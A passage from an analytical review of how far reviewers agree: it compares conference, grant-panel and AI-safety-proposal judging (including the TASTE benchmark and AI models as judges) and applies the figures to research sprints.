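They then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round ratings. A second set of reviewers would accept 47% of the papers accepted in 2027, down from 56% in 2023. Random selection would accept 32% of them again. The simulation also ranked papers by the score they would get if very many reviewers read them. Papers in the top tenth of that ranking were rejected one time in four in 2027 and about one time in eight in 2023. The ratings are real, but the second review, the ranking and the rejection rates for top papers all come from the simulation. The real ICLR decides after discussion,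 and in 2025 it accepted about three-quarters of the papers with the highest first-round scores.

Agreement fell between 2023 and 2025 because of range restriction across the whole pool, not because reviewers became more careless. The variance between papers dropped from 0.73 to 0.49 because fewer papers got clearly high ratings, while the variance among ratings of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell from the ratings whether a smaller share of papers were outstanding or reviewers had become reluctant to give high ratings.

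The share of papers on the simulated list that belonged there fell by 5.4 percentage points from 2026 to 2027. Noisier reviewing accounted for only 0.7 points of that drop. The rest came from having fewer reviews per paper (about three, down from nearly four) and fewer levels on the rating form (four, down from six). A sprint organiser controls both the number of reviews and the rating form.

### Agreement before and after discussion

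Huang's estimates and those of Arbuzov and colleagues differ mainly because of when reviewers gave the scores. Huang's dataset contains only final scores. When Arbuzov and colleagues fitted their own model to final scores for 2023 to 2025, they got single-reviewer agreement of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.43, almost exactly Huang's figures. Neither analysis found a trend in the final scores.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more. In 2025, among papers that authors did not withdraw, two reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before discussion and 0.33 after it. About 30% of ratings rose, mostly those well below the paper's other ratings, and 1.5% fell. Half of the ratings more than 2.5 points below the others rose, while only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above the others fell.

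Nearly all of the extra agreement was on papers that ICLR later accepted. Reviewers may have raised their scores because the rebuttal answered their objections, or because they could see that the paper would be accepted and did not want to keep opposing it. The records contain only the scores, so the reason is unclear.

If discussion had mainly taught reviewers something true about a paper, two committees discussing it separately should have moved towards the same answer. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the only one here that measured this, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, hardly any change. Some authors blurred the comparison by putting much more effort into answering the committee that already liked their paper. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee with the higher average score. That would tend to push the committees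 apart and could hide a real gain.

In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues described earlier, about a third of the papers that convergence moved onto the list belonged there, compared with half of the papers they displaced. A low rating in that simulation is as informative as a high one, so raising it for no reason discards useful evidence against the paper. The public scores don't show how often real discussion instead corrects a bad review.

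Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because a consistent mistake would shut out the same kind of paper every time. This probably applies to sprints too, since a team that one panel misjudges can enter another event.

Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found the same problem in panels of AI reviewers by comparing up to eight language models with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', so eight models scored papers only about as well as two or three people. During the simulated rebuttal and discussion, the models shifted in the same direction and kept their shared errors.

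Agreement within a committee overstates how far a second committee would agree with it. The 2014 model gives a single-reviewer agreement of 0.50, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a single-reviewer agreement of about 0.29. For 2021, Huang calculates 0.26 with four reviewers per committee or 0.32 with three. About 0.3 is probably the best estimate for conference reviewing that includes discussion, because it comes from committees that had no contact with each other.

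### What carries over to a sprint

Applying these results to sprints is an inference. If two panels of three sprint judges agreed as well as the NeurIPS committees did, the second would repeat about 4 of the first's 13 picks in the worked example with 216 entries. At the 11% repeat rate for NeurIPS orals and spotlights, the second panel would on average repeat fewer than one of the six outright winners.

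An organiser who reran the judging could easily overestimate how reliable it was. If two panels each picked 13 of the 216 entries and had 4 picks in common, they would disagree on only 18 entries and so agree on 92%. Two panels picking 13 entries at random would agree on 89% on average.

Several features of sprints probably reduce agreement between reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a conference review takes three hours. At that pace, a sprint judge with ten entries would need 30 hours. Sprint reports are shorter, but few volunteers are likely to have that much time. At NeurIPS 2014, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter and more generous, and their writers were slightly less confident. Cortes and Lawrence had too little data to tell whether late reviews also reduced agreement between the committees.

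Less reading time could also make judges agree because they miss the same errors. Some NeurIPS disagreements arose because one committee caught an error the other missed. If neither panel has time to run a team's code, both may overlook a bug and give the entry the same high score.

Sprint teams usually don't get to write a rebuttal. Judging by the 2021 correlations, this doesn't reduce agreement between panels much. It could still matter to a team whose judge misread the report, because the team couldn't correct the mistake.

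Judges should agree more about sprint entries, which probably vary more in merit than NeurIPS submissions. People generally submit to NeurIPS when they think a paper has a chance, whereas a sprint's entries range from unfinished projects by beginners to work by experienced researchers. If the variance in merit doubles and the judges' errors stay the same size, single-reviewer agreement rises from 0.29 to 0.45, and the reliability of three judges' average rises from 0.55 to 0.71. A second panel would then choose five or six of the first panel's 13 picks.

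That is the optimistic case, because it assumes the extra variety is spread evenly over the whole range. If the variety comes mostly from weak entries, as at the Georgia Tech event, it will not help judges choose among the best, which the algorithms committees also struggled to do in 2018.

Agreement also varied by criterion. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 gave each paper an overall quality score and marked whether it could have a major impact. The two committees' quality scores correlated at 0.55, but their impact scores at only 0.27. Part of the gap may come from the form, which offered only two answers for impact. Still, sprint judges have to score importance as well as execution, on a project that a team has worked on for two days. That makes their job closer to that of a grant panel, which decides on proposed work.

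## How well grant panels agree about work not yet done

Grant reviewers have to forecast whether a plan will work and whether the result will matter, while conference reviewers judge finished papers. Sprint judges make the same kind of forecast when they score an entry's importance, as Apart does when it picks teams for the Studio. Grant review is therefore a closer parallel than conference review for those decisions.

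Funders also ask reviewers for similar scores. For many years, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored an application's significance, innovation, approach, investigator and research environment, then gave an overall score. Since 2019, three of the four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied have used excellence, impact and implementation as criteria. One big difference is that grant applicants usually have a publication record, which many sprint participants lack.

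### Four panels and 25 applications

Outsiders cannot watch NIH panels, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four of their own for *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They collected 25 applications for cancer research grants that NIH had eventually funded. NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt, and for the other nine the researchers used the earlier version it had rejected. They replaced all the names and recruited 42 scientists who had held NIH cancer grants as reviewers. Each panel received most of the applications, and three of its members scored each one from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) before the panel met.

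The four panels were about equally strict, with average first scores between 3.3 and 3.6, but they disagreed about individual applications. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement interpreted much like a correlation coefficient, was 0.08 across all the reviewers. NIH panels discuss only the half of their applications with the best first scores. Just two of the experiment's 25 applications were discussed by all four panels.

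In 2018, Pier and several of the same colleagues published a second analysis, of the scores and critiques that 43 reviewers had written on their own before any meeting. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), reviewers who scored the same application did not agree at all. Each reviewer's scores fitted the strengths and weaknesses that reviewer had listed, but reviewers differed widely in the score they gave for a given number of weaknesses.

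Two reviewers can notice the same flaws and still give different scores. In the recordings of the 2017 panels, one reviewer called an application average and gave it a 4. A colleague objected that this sounded more like a 5, and the reviewer agreed that the 4 was meant to encourage the applicants to try again. Sprint judges probably feel the same temptation when they score a student's first project.

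*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) tested how consistently reviewers turn a proposal's strengths and weaknesses into a score. It gave 605 experienced reviewers summaries that already listed those strengths and weaknesses. For a proposal without weaknesses, 55% of the reviewers gave the same overall score, a 2. For a proposal with a risky approach and a risky investigator, only 29% chose the most common score, a 5, and the spread of scores was about 45% wider. The wider spread is the relevant one for sprints, because almost every entry has weaknesses after 48 hours.

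Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored the same summaries again. For three of the four kinds of summary, between 53% and 62% of the variance between reviewers in the overall score persisted. None persisted for the summary with only a risky approach, but only 26 people rescored that one. The variance that did not persist reflects occasion noise and any effect of the second form, which used only words where the first used words and numbers.

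### Applications that were all fairly good

NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, so the pool lacked the weak applications that reviewers find easy to agree on. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) raised this objection in *When zero may not be zero* and measured agreement in complete pools. They used first scores for 2,076 NIH applications and 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at the Institute, and the reliability of three reviewers' average score was 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only about the best 70% of applications, their estimates fell to zero.

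They also point out that, with two or three reviewers per application, the usual method can give an estimate of exactly zero when the true agreement is modest but positive. The margin of error for the 2018 analysis ran from 0 to 0.14.

The objection is correct, but it probably explains only part of the result. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best 70% using the same scores in which they then measured agreement. This reduces differences between applications but not between reviewers, so it lowers r more than a filter by other people would. NIH's reviewers filtered the 25 applications, and Erosheva and colleagues put the cut at about the top 18%. In the merit-plus-noise model, if NIH had chosen that 18% on the average of three scores, r among them would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21. This value is still above the margin of error for the 25, which also included nine versions that NIH had turned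 down and that should have raised r further.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had better data on the same kind of pool, with about 26 reviewers per application instead of three. They analysed reviews by 412 scientists of 48 NIH applications. NIH had funded half of these at the first attempt, and the other half were again earlier versions that it had turned down. The average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which corresponds to an r of about 0.08. Reviewers agree a little about applications of this quality, but less than the model predicts.

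One possible reason is that the merit of grant applications is skewed rather than bell-shaped, with a large group of decent applications that are hard to tell apart and a tail of weak ones that produces most of the agreement in a complete pool. This fits the data from Erosheva and colleagues, whose reviewers distinguished better among the worst applications than among the best. The entries at the Georgia Tech hackathon were probably distributed similarly.

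Agreement also depends on what reviewers are scoring. Forscher and colleagues estimate that it would take 12 reviewers to bring the overall score to a reliability of 0.5. An application's significance would take 17 to 21, which implies an r of about 0.05. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, for whom three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers count publications and past grants, a shortcut that different people apply in the same way whether or not it is a good guide. Sprint judges often can't do this. At the Mexican hubs, for instance, no participant had published in AI safety, so judges lacked the criterion on which grant reviewers agree most and still had to assess importance, where grant reviewers agree least.

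### One reviewer or the average of several

Researchers have worried about how well grant reviewers agree since at least 1981, when Cole, Cole and Simon published *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, about the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Some later studies report how well single reviewers agree, while others report the reliability of an average across reviewers. Comparing one kind of figure with the other makes the studies appear to conflict when they don't. The table gives both figures for each pool, with the number of reviewers in each average.

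| Applications | One reviewer | Average of several reviewers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 150 proposals (1991 analysis) | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Australian Research Council, top 78% of proposals | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Austrian Science Fund, 8,329 proposals | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| NIH, 2,076 applications | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) | Erosheva and colleagues |
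| NIH, 48 projects it eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 (3) | Forscher and colleagues |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 0.50 (3.5) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 0.61 (4.5) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7) | Hesselberg and colleagues |

In the complete pools, single-reviewer agreement is mostly between 0.2 and 0.35, close to the figure of about 0.3 from the duplicated NeurIPS reviews. Reviewers seem to agree about plans nearly as well as about finished papers. That is mildly encouraging for sprints, although a grant's overall score also depends on criteria that are easier to judge than importance.

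Some studies have found much higher agreement, including one cited by Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017) in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* In that study, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found that reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants gave very similar scores, both before and after they met. They suggest this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly every proposal gets a high mark, reviewers can give similar scores and still be unable to rank the proposals, as at the Foundation Dam.

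### Disagreement at four Norwegian funders

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from 2013 to 2024 and kept 89,284 reviews after removing incomplete records and applications with only one comparable review. They had registered their analysis and 15 predictions in advance. The results supported four of the predictions, showed no significant effect for seven, and went in the opposite direction for four.

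Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each review's score lay from the average score for that application. The mean distance was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. They looked for factors that made reviewers deviate more or less, and found only small effects. Reviewers with the main responsibility for an application deviated 6% less than ordinary panel members. Single-gender groups deviated about 2% less than evenly mixed ones. Neither grant size nor the share of young reviewers made a clear difference. The largest effect was that subject experts disagreed 15% more, though the researchers had expected them to agree more.

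Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in these distances, and differences between applications accounted for 24.1%. The model left 55.2% unexplained. Almost all the rest was a difference between funders, which nearly vanished without the Kavli Trust and its 12 reviewers. The researchers conclude that disagreement comes mainly from ambiguity in the applications and ordinary noise in judgment.

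These percentages are shares of the variation in disagreement, not of the variation in scores. The 3.1% is more informative than the other two. Some of the 24.1% is arithmetic, because when two reviewers score an application, both are always the same distance from their average. The residual would be large even if every reviewer made random errors of the same typical size on every application. The distances would then have a standard deviation of about 0.43, compared with the actual 0.47. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence that some applications are especially ambiguous. It is better evidence that few reviewers are habitual outliers, which fits with how little correcting for severity helped.

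### What happens when a panel talks

In the experiment by Pier and colleagues, agreement rose within panels but fell between them after the panels met. Average alpha within a panel rose from 0.09 to 0.67, while alpha between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points. These results only partly support the reply by some defenders of grant review that the earlier figures come from reviewers working alone, whereas a real panel meets and settles its differences.

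Two panels reviewed the same application, and in each, the three assigned reviewers' initial scores averaged 3.0. In one panel the average stayed at 3.0. In the other, all three reviewers had moved to a 4 by the end of the discussion, and the chair remarked that a 4 was generous given the serious concerns they had raised. All three then changed their scores to a 5. The application's final scores were 30 and 50, on a scale where 10 is the best and 90 the worst. A third panel never discussed the application because its reviewers' initial scores were too poor.

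The rules of the meeting create some of the agreement. The three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and NIH expects everyone else to score within that range or announce that they are outside it. A dozen final scores therefore reflect far fewer than a dozen independent opinions. Carnes and Pier (2017) also report in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* that scores converged more in panels that spent longer discussing what the scores meant. The correlation was 0.94, but it was based on only four panels. Each panel probably settled on its own meaning for a score such as 4.

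The evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels is weak. The increase across 12 applications just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the applications came from the restricted pool. Other comparisons suggest that discussion makes little difference to agreement between panels. Pier and colleagues describe an experiment at the Academy of Finland that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which reviewed the same 65 health research applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees hardly changed after discussion.

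A second panel that works separately seems to help. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a 2022 review, describes a randomised trial at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in which two independent panels scored applications for early-career fellowships. Agreement and the reliability of the decisions both improved, as we would expect from averaging.

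### What a sprint organiser can fix

If sprint judges are like grant reviewers, which nobody has tested, training them or dropping the harshest ones would remove only a small part of the noise in their scores. Suppose r is 0.23, as at the Research Council of Norway, and three judges read each entry, so that R is 0.47. Suppose also that differences in severity make up 9% of the variance in scores, as they did at NeurIPS 2014. Correcting for all of these differences would raise R to 0.50, while adding a fourth judge per entry would raise it to 0.54. The correction would help as much as the fourth judge only if differences in severity made up about a fifth of the variance.

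Dropping a harsh judge without a replacement also leaves that judge's entries with two readings instead of three. This lowers R from 0.47 to 0.37, so rescaling the judge's scores is usually better.

Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, of ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers. The review found no clear evidence that any training method works. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and example applications for each score are more promising, but expect small gains from these as well. A sprint organiser could easily describe work that would score a 3 and work that would score a 7 before the judges start reading. A second panel could reuse this written scale unchanged, which it couldn't do with a calibration meeting.

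More careful reading would also help somewhat. The 6% smaller deviation among reviewers with the main responsibility corresponds to about 12% less noise variance, whereas averaging two independent judges halves that variance. If volunteer hours are fixed, two ordinary readings probably give a more stable result than one thorough reading, though the thorough reader may catch a bug that both of the others miss.

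Reviewing entries as short as a sprint report may not reduce reliability much either, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, a 2021 study at the Swiss National Science Foundation, cites a comparison in which smaller panels and shorter proposals led to about 75% agreement with the standard procedure. If a funder supported one application in five, two random selections would agree on 68% of applications.

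Panels now use the same scores to discard weak applications and to choose among the rest. Erosheva and colleagues suggest using ratings only to discard weak applications, after which fresh reviewers might compare the remaining ones directly with each other. They call for a study of such systems. A sprint could easily try this on its 20 or 30 best entries, but the judges would still need some shared idea of what makes one project better than another. Alignment researchers may agree less on this than grant reviewers, who mostly work in fields with established methods.

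## How far alignment researchers and AI models agree on which proposals are good

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals. To do this, the team first had to measure how far safety researchers agree about them. The experiment, a project of the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, is closer to sprint judging than the evidence from conferences and grant panels is, but the safety researchers scored short proposals, whereas sprint judges score finished entries.

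### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, who spend four months on a safety project. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out questions that might have led to these proposals. One question was what research would help a team whose defences against prompt injection do well in tests but fail against new attacks in real use. (Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model reads.)

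The model then wrote 80 short proposals per question. AI graders and an AI agent cut these to three per question, using some human feedback and favoring ideas that resembled the human-written ones. This left 135 proposals of about 280 words each, answering 45 questions.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals. They came from MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Four of them scored each proposal from 1, for a typical AI-written idea, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time alignment researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.

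The four researchers first scored the proposals alone, taking about six minutes on each. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, after which both members could revise their scores. The two pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not influenced them. They measured how often two researchers ranked two proposals in the same order, excluding ties. Random ordering would produce 50% agreement.

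### Agreement before and after discussion

Working alone, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. In the merit-plus-noise model, two judges put two entries in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

so 53% corresponds to a single-reviewer agreement (r) of about 0.09. An r of 0.3, the estimate for conference reviewing, would give 60%. The result is closer to the r of about 0.08 that Forscher and colleagues found among grant applications that NIH eventually funded. But it comes from only 328 comparisons, many of them involving the same proposals, so the true rate could be anywhere from just under 50% to about 60%.

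AI graders had already removed most of the proposals, which probably narrowed the range of scores and lowered agreement here too. Of the 1,071 scores the researchers gave before and after discussion, 72% were a 2 or a 3, and only 20 were a 5.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
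| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not improve agreement with the other pair, which fell from 53% to 49% across all judgments, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Discussion hardly changed agreement between the committees at NeurIPS 2021 either.

Agreement rose after discussion only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Averaging the two partners' first scores gave 57%, so averaging doesn't explain the increase. Perhaps discussion helped people see which of their opinions could withstand an objection.

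After discussion, researchers were strongly confident in only about a fifth of the comparisons. The 68% figure comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points in either direction. Baig and colleagues could discard the comparisons that researchers were unsure about, but a sprint organiser has to decide on every entry.

### How the benchmark reached 77%

Baig and colleagues turned these judgments into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI models. They kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. Ten researchers each scored about 54 proposals, which gave roughly 14,000 pairs scored by the same researcher. Only 166 met both conditions, and limiting each proposal to at most ten appearances left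 92.

Other researchers' scores agreed with 77% of the preferences in the benchmark. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. Their summary of the work reports 83% agreement where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the 92 proposal pairs.

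The 77% agreement rate depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. When Baig and colleagues varied which pairs they removed to meet the limit of ten appearances, the rate ranged from 70% to 82%. It was about 70% for the 52 pairs that included none of the four most common proposals. They also tested the filters on the data they used to build the benchmark, which probably makes agreement look a little better than it would be with new researchers. Just three people supplied 79 of the 92 preferences.

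The figure therefore describes the easiest decisions, where one judge is sure and sees a large gap. Sprint judges who discard clearly weak entries may do about as well. The 53% is more relevant to ranking entries that have already passed a filter.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarise the 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. The remedies in the last column of the table are inferences that the team did not test.

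| Main cause | Share | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Fixed weights or separate scores |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | More reading time |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% | A literature search or a specialist judge |
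| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer report or a question to the team |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

Giving judges more time would probably prevent most misreadings and, if they used it to search the literature, many of the cases where they didn't know of earlier work. These two causes account for about a quarter of the disagreements. The two most common causes account for 44%, and more reading time would not remove them.

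One pair of researchers disagreed about research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One gave the top rank to a proposal to check whether jailbreak methods leave recognisable traces, because it was the simplest first step. The other thought it wasn't novel and preferred another proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After talking, the first researcher gave both proposals the same score. Although they understood each other, they valued different things, so each kept their order of preference.

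Sprint judges should disagree somewhat less about facts than reviewers of proposals do, because a sprint entry already contains some results. But they still have to predict what a larger project would find in order to score the entry's importance.

### How far the result applies to sprints

Ten people from two organisations can't represent the whole field, and all ten did empirical technical research. Sprint panels often include governance researchers as well, which gives them more to disagree about. The ten sometimes judged proposals outside their speciality, as volunteer sprint judges probably do too. The strong-confidence filter reduces this problem in the benchmark but not in the 53% figure.

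The proposals also covered a narrow range. An AI model wrote all the ones that the researchers scored, and nearly all the human-written proposals behind them were about three areas of technical safety. Baig and colleagues also report a separate comparison that included paraphrased human-written proposals, where agreement was again around 50%. This is some evidence that the researchers didn't disagree just because AI-written proposals are all alike. The researchers in that comparison neither rated their confidence nor discussed their scores, and Baig and colleagues think these researchers needed more time.

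Judges also disagreed in a small trial in a real selection round. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues chose the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and submitted them to the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors, who did not know that an AI had written them, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are too few to prove anything, but the team probably did not expect such a gap.

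Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the experiment can't show which researchers were right. Even a very confident majority could be wrong about which safety problems matter.

The result gives a pessimistic estimate for sprints. If three judges with an r of 0.09 scored each of 216 entries, the reliability of their average would be 0.23. A second panel would choose, on average, fewer than two of the first panel's 13 picks, compared with 0.8 by chance. Sprint entries vary more in quality than these proposals did, and judges can check how well the work was done, so the real reliability is probably higher. But it may not be much higher for scores on importance alone among entries that passed a first cut.

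### Higher agreement about arguments

Researchers agree more when they judge whether an argument works. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and similar subjects. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the text, how damaging the critique was and whether its claims were correct.

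One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, namely that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains a moral claim. Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. They gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which locates the hidden moral claim in the second premise.

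To test agreement, four to six people rated 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, where they were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself. Before the meetings, each rater's average distance from the group's final ratings was 0.08 to 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale. Afterwards it was 0.06 to 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

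Large disagreements arose most often because people had interpreted a text differently, which rereading and discussion can fix. Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123, and by 0.077 after she double-checked most of them before the meetings. This is some evidence that a second reading helps, although her checked ratings probably fed into the average.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the percentages from Baig and colleagues. Many of the critiques were plainly bad, which makes agreement easier, and everyone attended the same meetings, so there was no second group to test whether another discussion would have reached the same ratings. The difference in subject probably matters too, because a reader can check an argument on the page, but the success of a proposed experiment depends on facts nobody knows yet.

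This suggests that sprint judges could agree fairly well on whether a report's evidence supports its claims. Evaluators at The Unjournal likewise agreed much more about methods than about how far a paper advances knowledge. The meetings that reached this level of agreement took eight or nine minutes per critique. At that rate, judging 216 sprint entries would take about 30 hours, and judging only the best 30 would take a little over four. Sprint reports would probably take more time, since they are much longer than the critiques.

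### How AI models did on the same proposals

Baig and colleagues gave their 92 pairs to 19 AI models released up to July 2026 and asked which proposal the researcher had preferred. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 77% for other researchers.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of skill. Better evidence is that its score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

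Several models were sensitive to the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed the probability a model assigned to its preference by up to 25 percentage points on average. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the more sensitive models still tended to be less accurate. The probabilities also changed somewhat when a model answered the same question twice in the same order, so not all of the change came from swapping the proposals.

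The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on how well they answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

Baig and colleagues then had the models compare the proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their importance scores (0.56 to 0.83), but those scores hardly predicted the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty scores predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. So part of the gap between models and researchers comes from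 weighting the criteria differently, as the researchers also did among themselves.

Being good at judging arguments does not seem to be enough to judge safety proposals well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines an enlarged set of 1,461 rated arguments with tests of consistency and decision theory. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 out of a realistic maximum of about 91. But the same model scored 51% on the safety proposals.

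### Consistent AI committees

AI judges can be much more consistent than human ones. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with four AI models. Each model reviewed a set of machine-learning papers, compared them in pairs and ranked them. Zhao and colleagues counted the top quarter as accepted, then compared the accepted lists from two runs of the same model and from different models.

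Two runs of one model disagreed on fewer papers than the human committees at NeurIPS, who disagreed on 23% in 2021 and 26% in 2014. The same was true of two models from the same developer. Many pairs of models from different developers also disagreed on fewer papers than the committees did, but some disagreed on more than the 37.5% expected from random selection for lists of this length.

Running one model twice is like having the same person judge twice. It captures occasion noise but, unlike the NeurIPS experiments, not differences in taste or severity between judges. Comparing models from different developers is closer to what NeurIPS did. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mueller found, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

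Zhao and colleagues found that the real conferences more often accepted papers with higher AI ratings, but those decisions are noisy. The rubric behind the reviews came from a search for criteria that predict a paper's first-year citations, so the ratings may reflect how popular a paper is likely to be. The experiment shows that AI committees can be reliable, but it doesn't show that they pick the most valuable work.

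### AI judges that reject too little

A judge who likes nearly everything does little to help discard weak entries. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate hypotheses that AI models had written from the research puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and gave the same rubric to three AI judges.

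No AI judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35, though this is not low compared with the correlation of about 0.3 between two conference reviewers. The models failed more clearly in how they used the 1-to-9 scale. Scientists gave weak ideas harsh scores, while the models scored almost everything in the upper middle. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores widened the spread only slightly.

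The models' scores fell within a narrow range and many were nearly identical, so an organiser would struggle to use them to pick the best hypotheses. When the models instead compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices changed when Bao and colleagues rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

Bao and colleagues found that training a fairly small model on the scientists' preferences helped it predict them better than another reviewer did. The model could do this without being a better judge of merit than the reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.30, even a judge who knew every entry's merit exactly would correlate with one reviewer's scores at only 0.55, the square root of 0.30. That is still well above 0.30, so a model that has learned the reviewers' common taste can easily beat a second reviewer, even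 if that taste is wrong.

AI judges also seem to favour AI-written work. Two of the judges in that study rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, one by 6.67 to 4.36, but the scientists' ratings did not support this. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beyond Better Ideas*, using work that looks more like sprint entries. Teams of students wrote 70 one-page proposals on machine-learning questions, some with AI assistance and some without. Human reviewers scored the two groups almost equally, but GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the AI-assisted proposals.

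The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, and the model may have scored some proposals higher because of their questions. GPT-4.1's scores came closest to the human ones, but it still ranked the proposals differently. An organiser who compared only the average scores of AI and human judges would miss the difference in ranking.

These results are for models released in 2025, and newer models may have fewer of these faults. If newer models still prefer AI-written text, a sprint with AI judges would reward teams for using AI to write their reports.

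### Ranking experiments before running them

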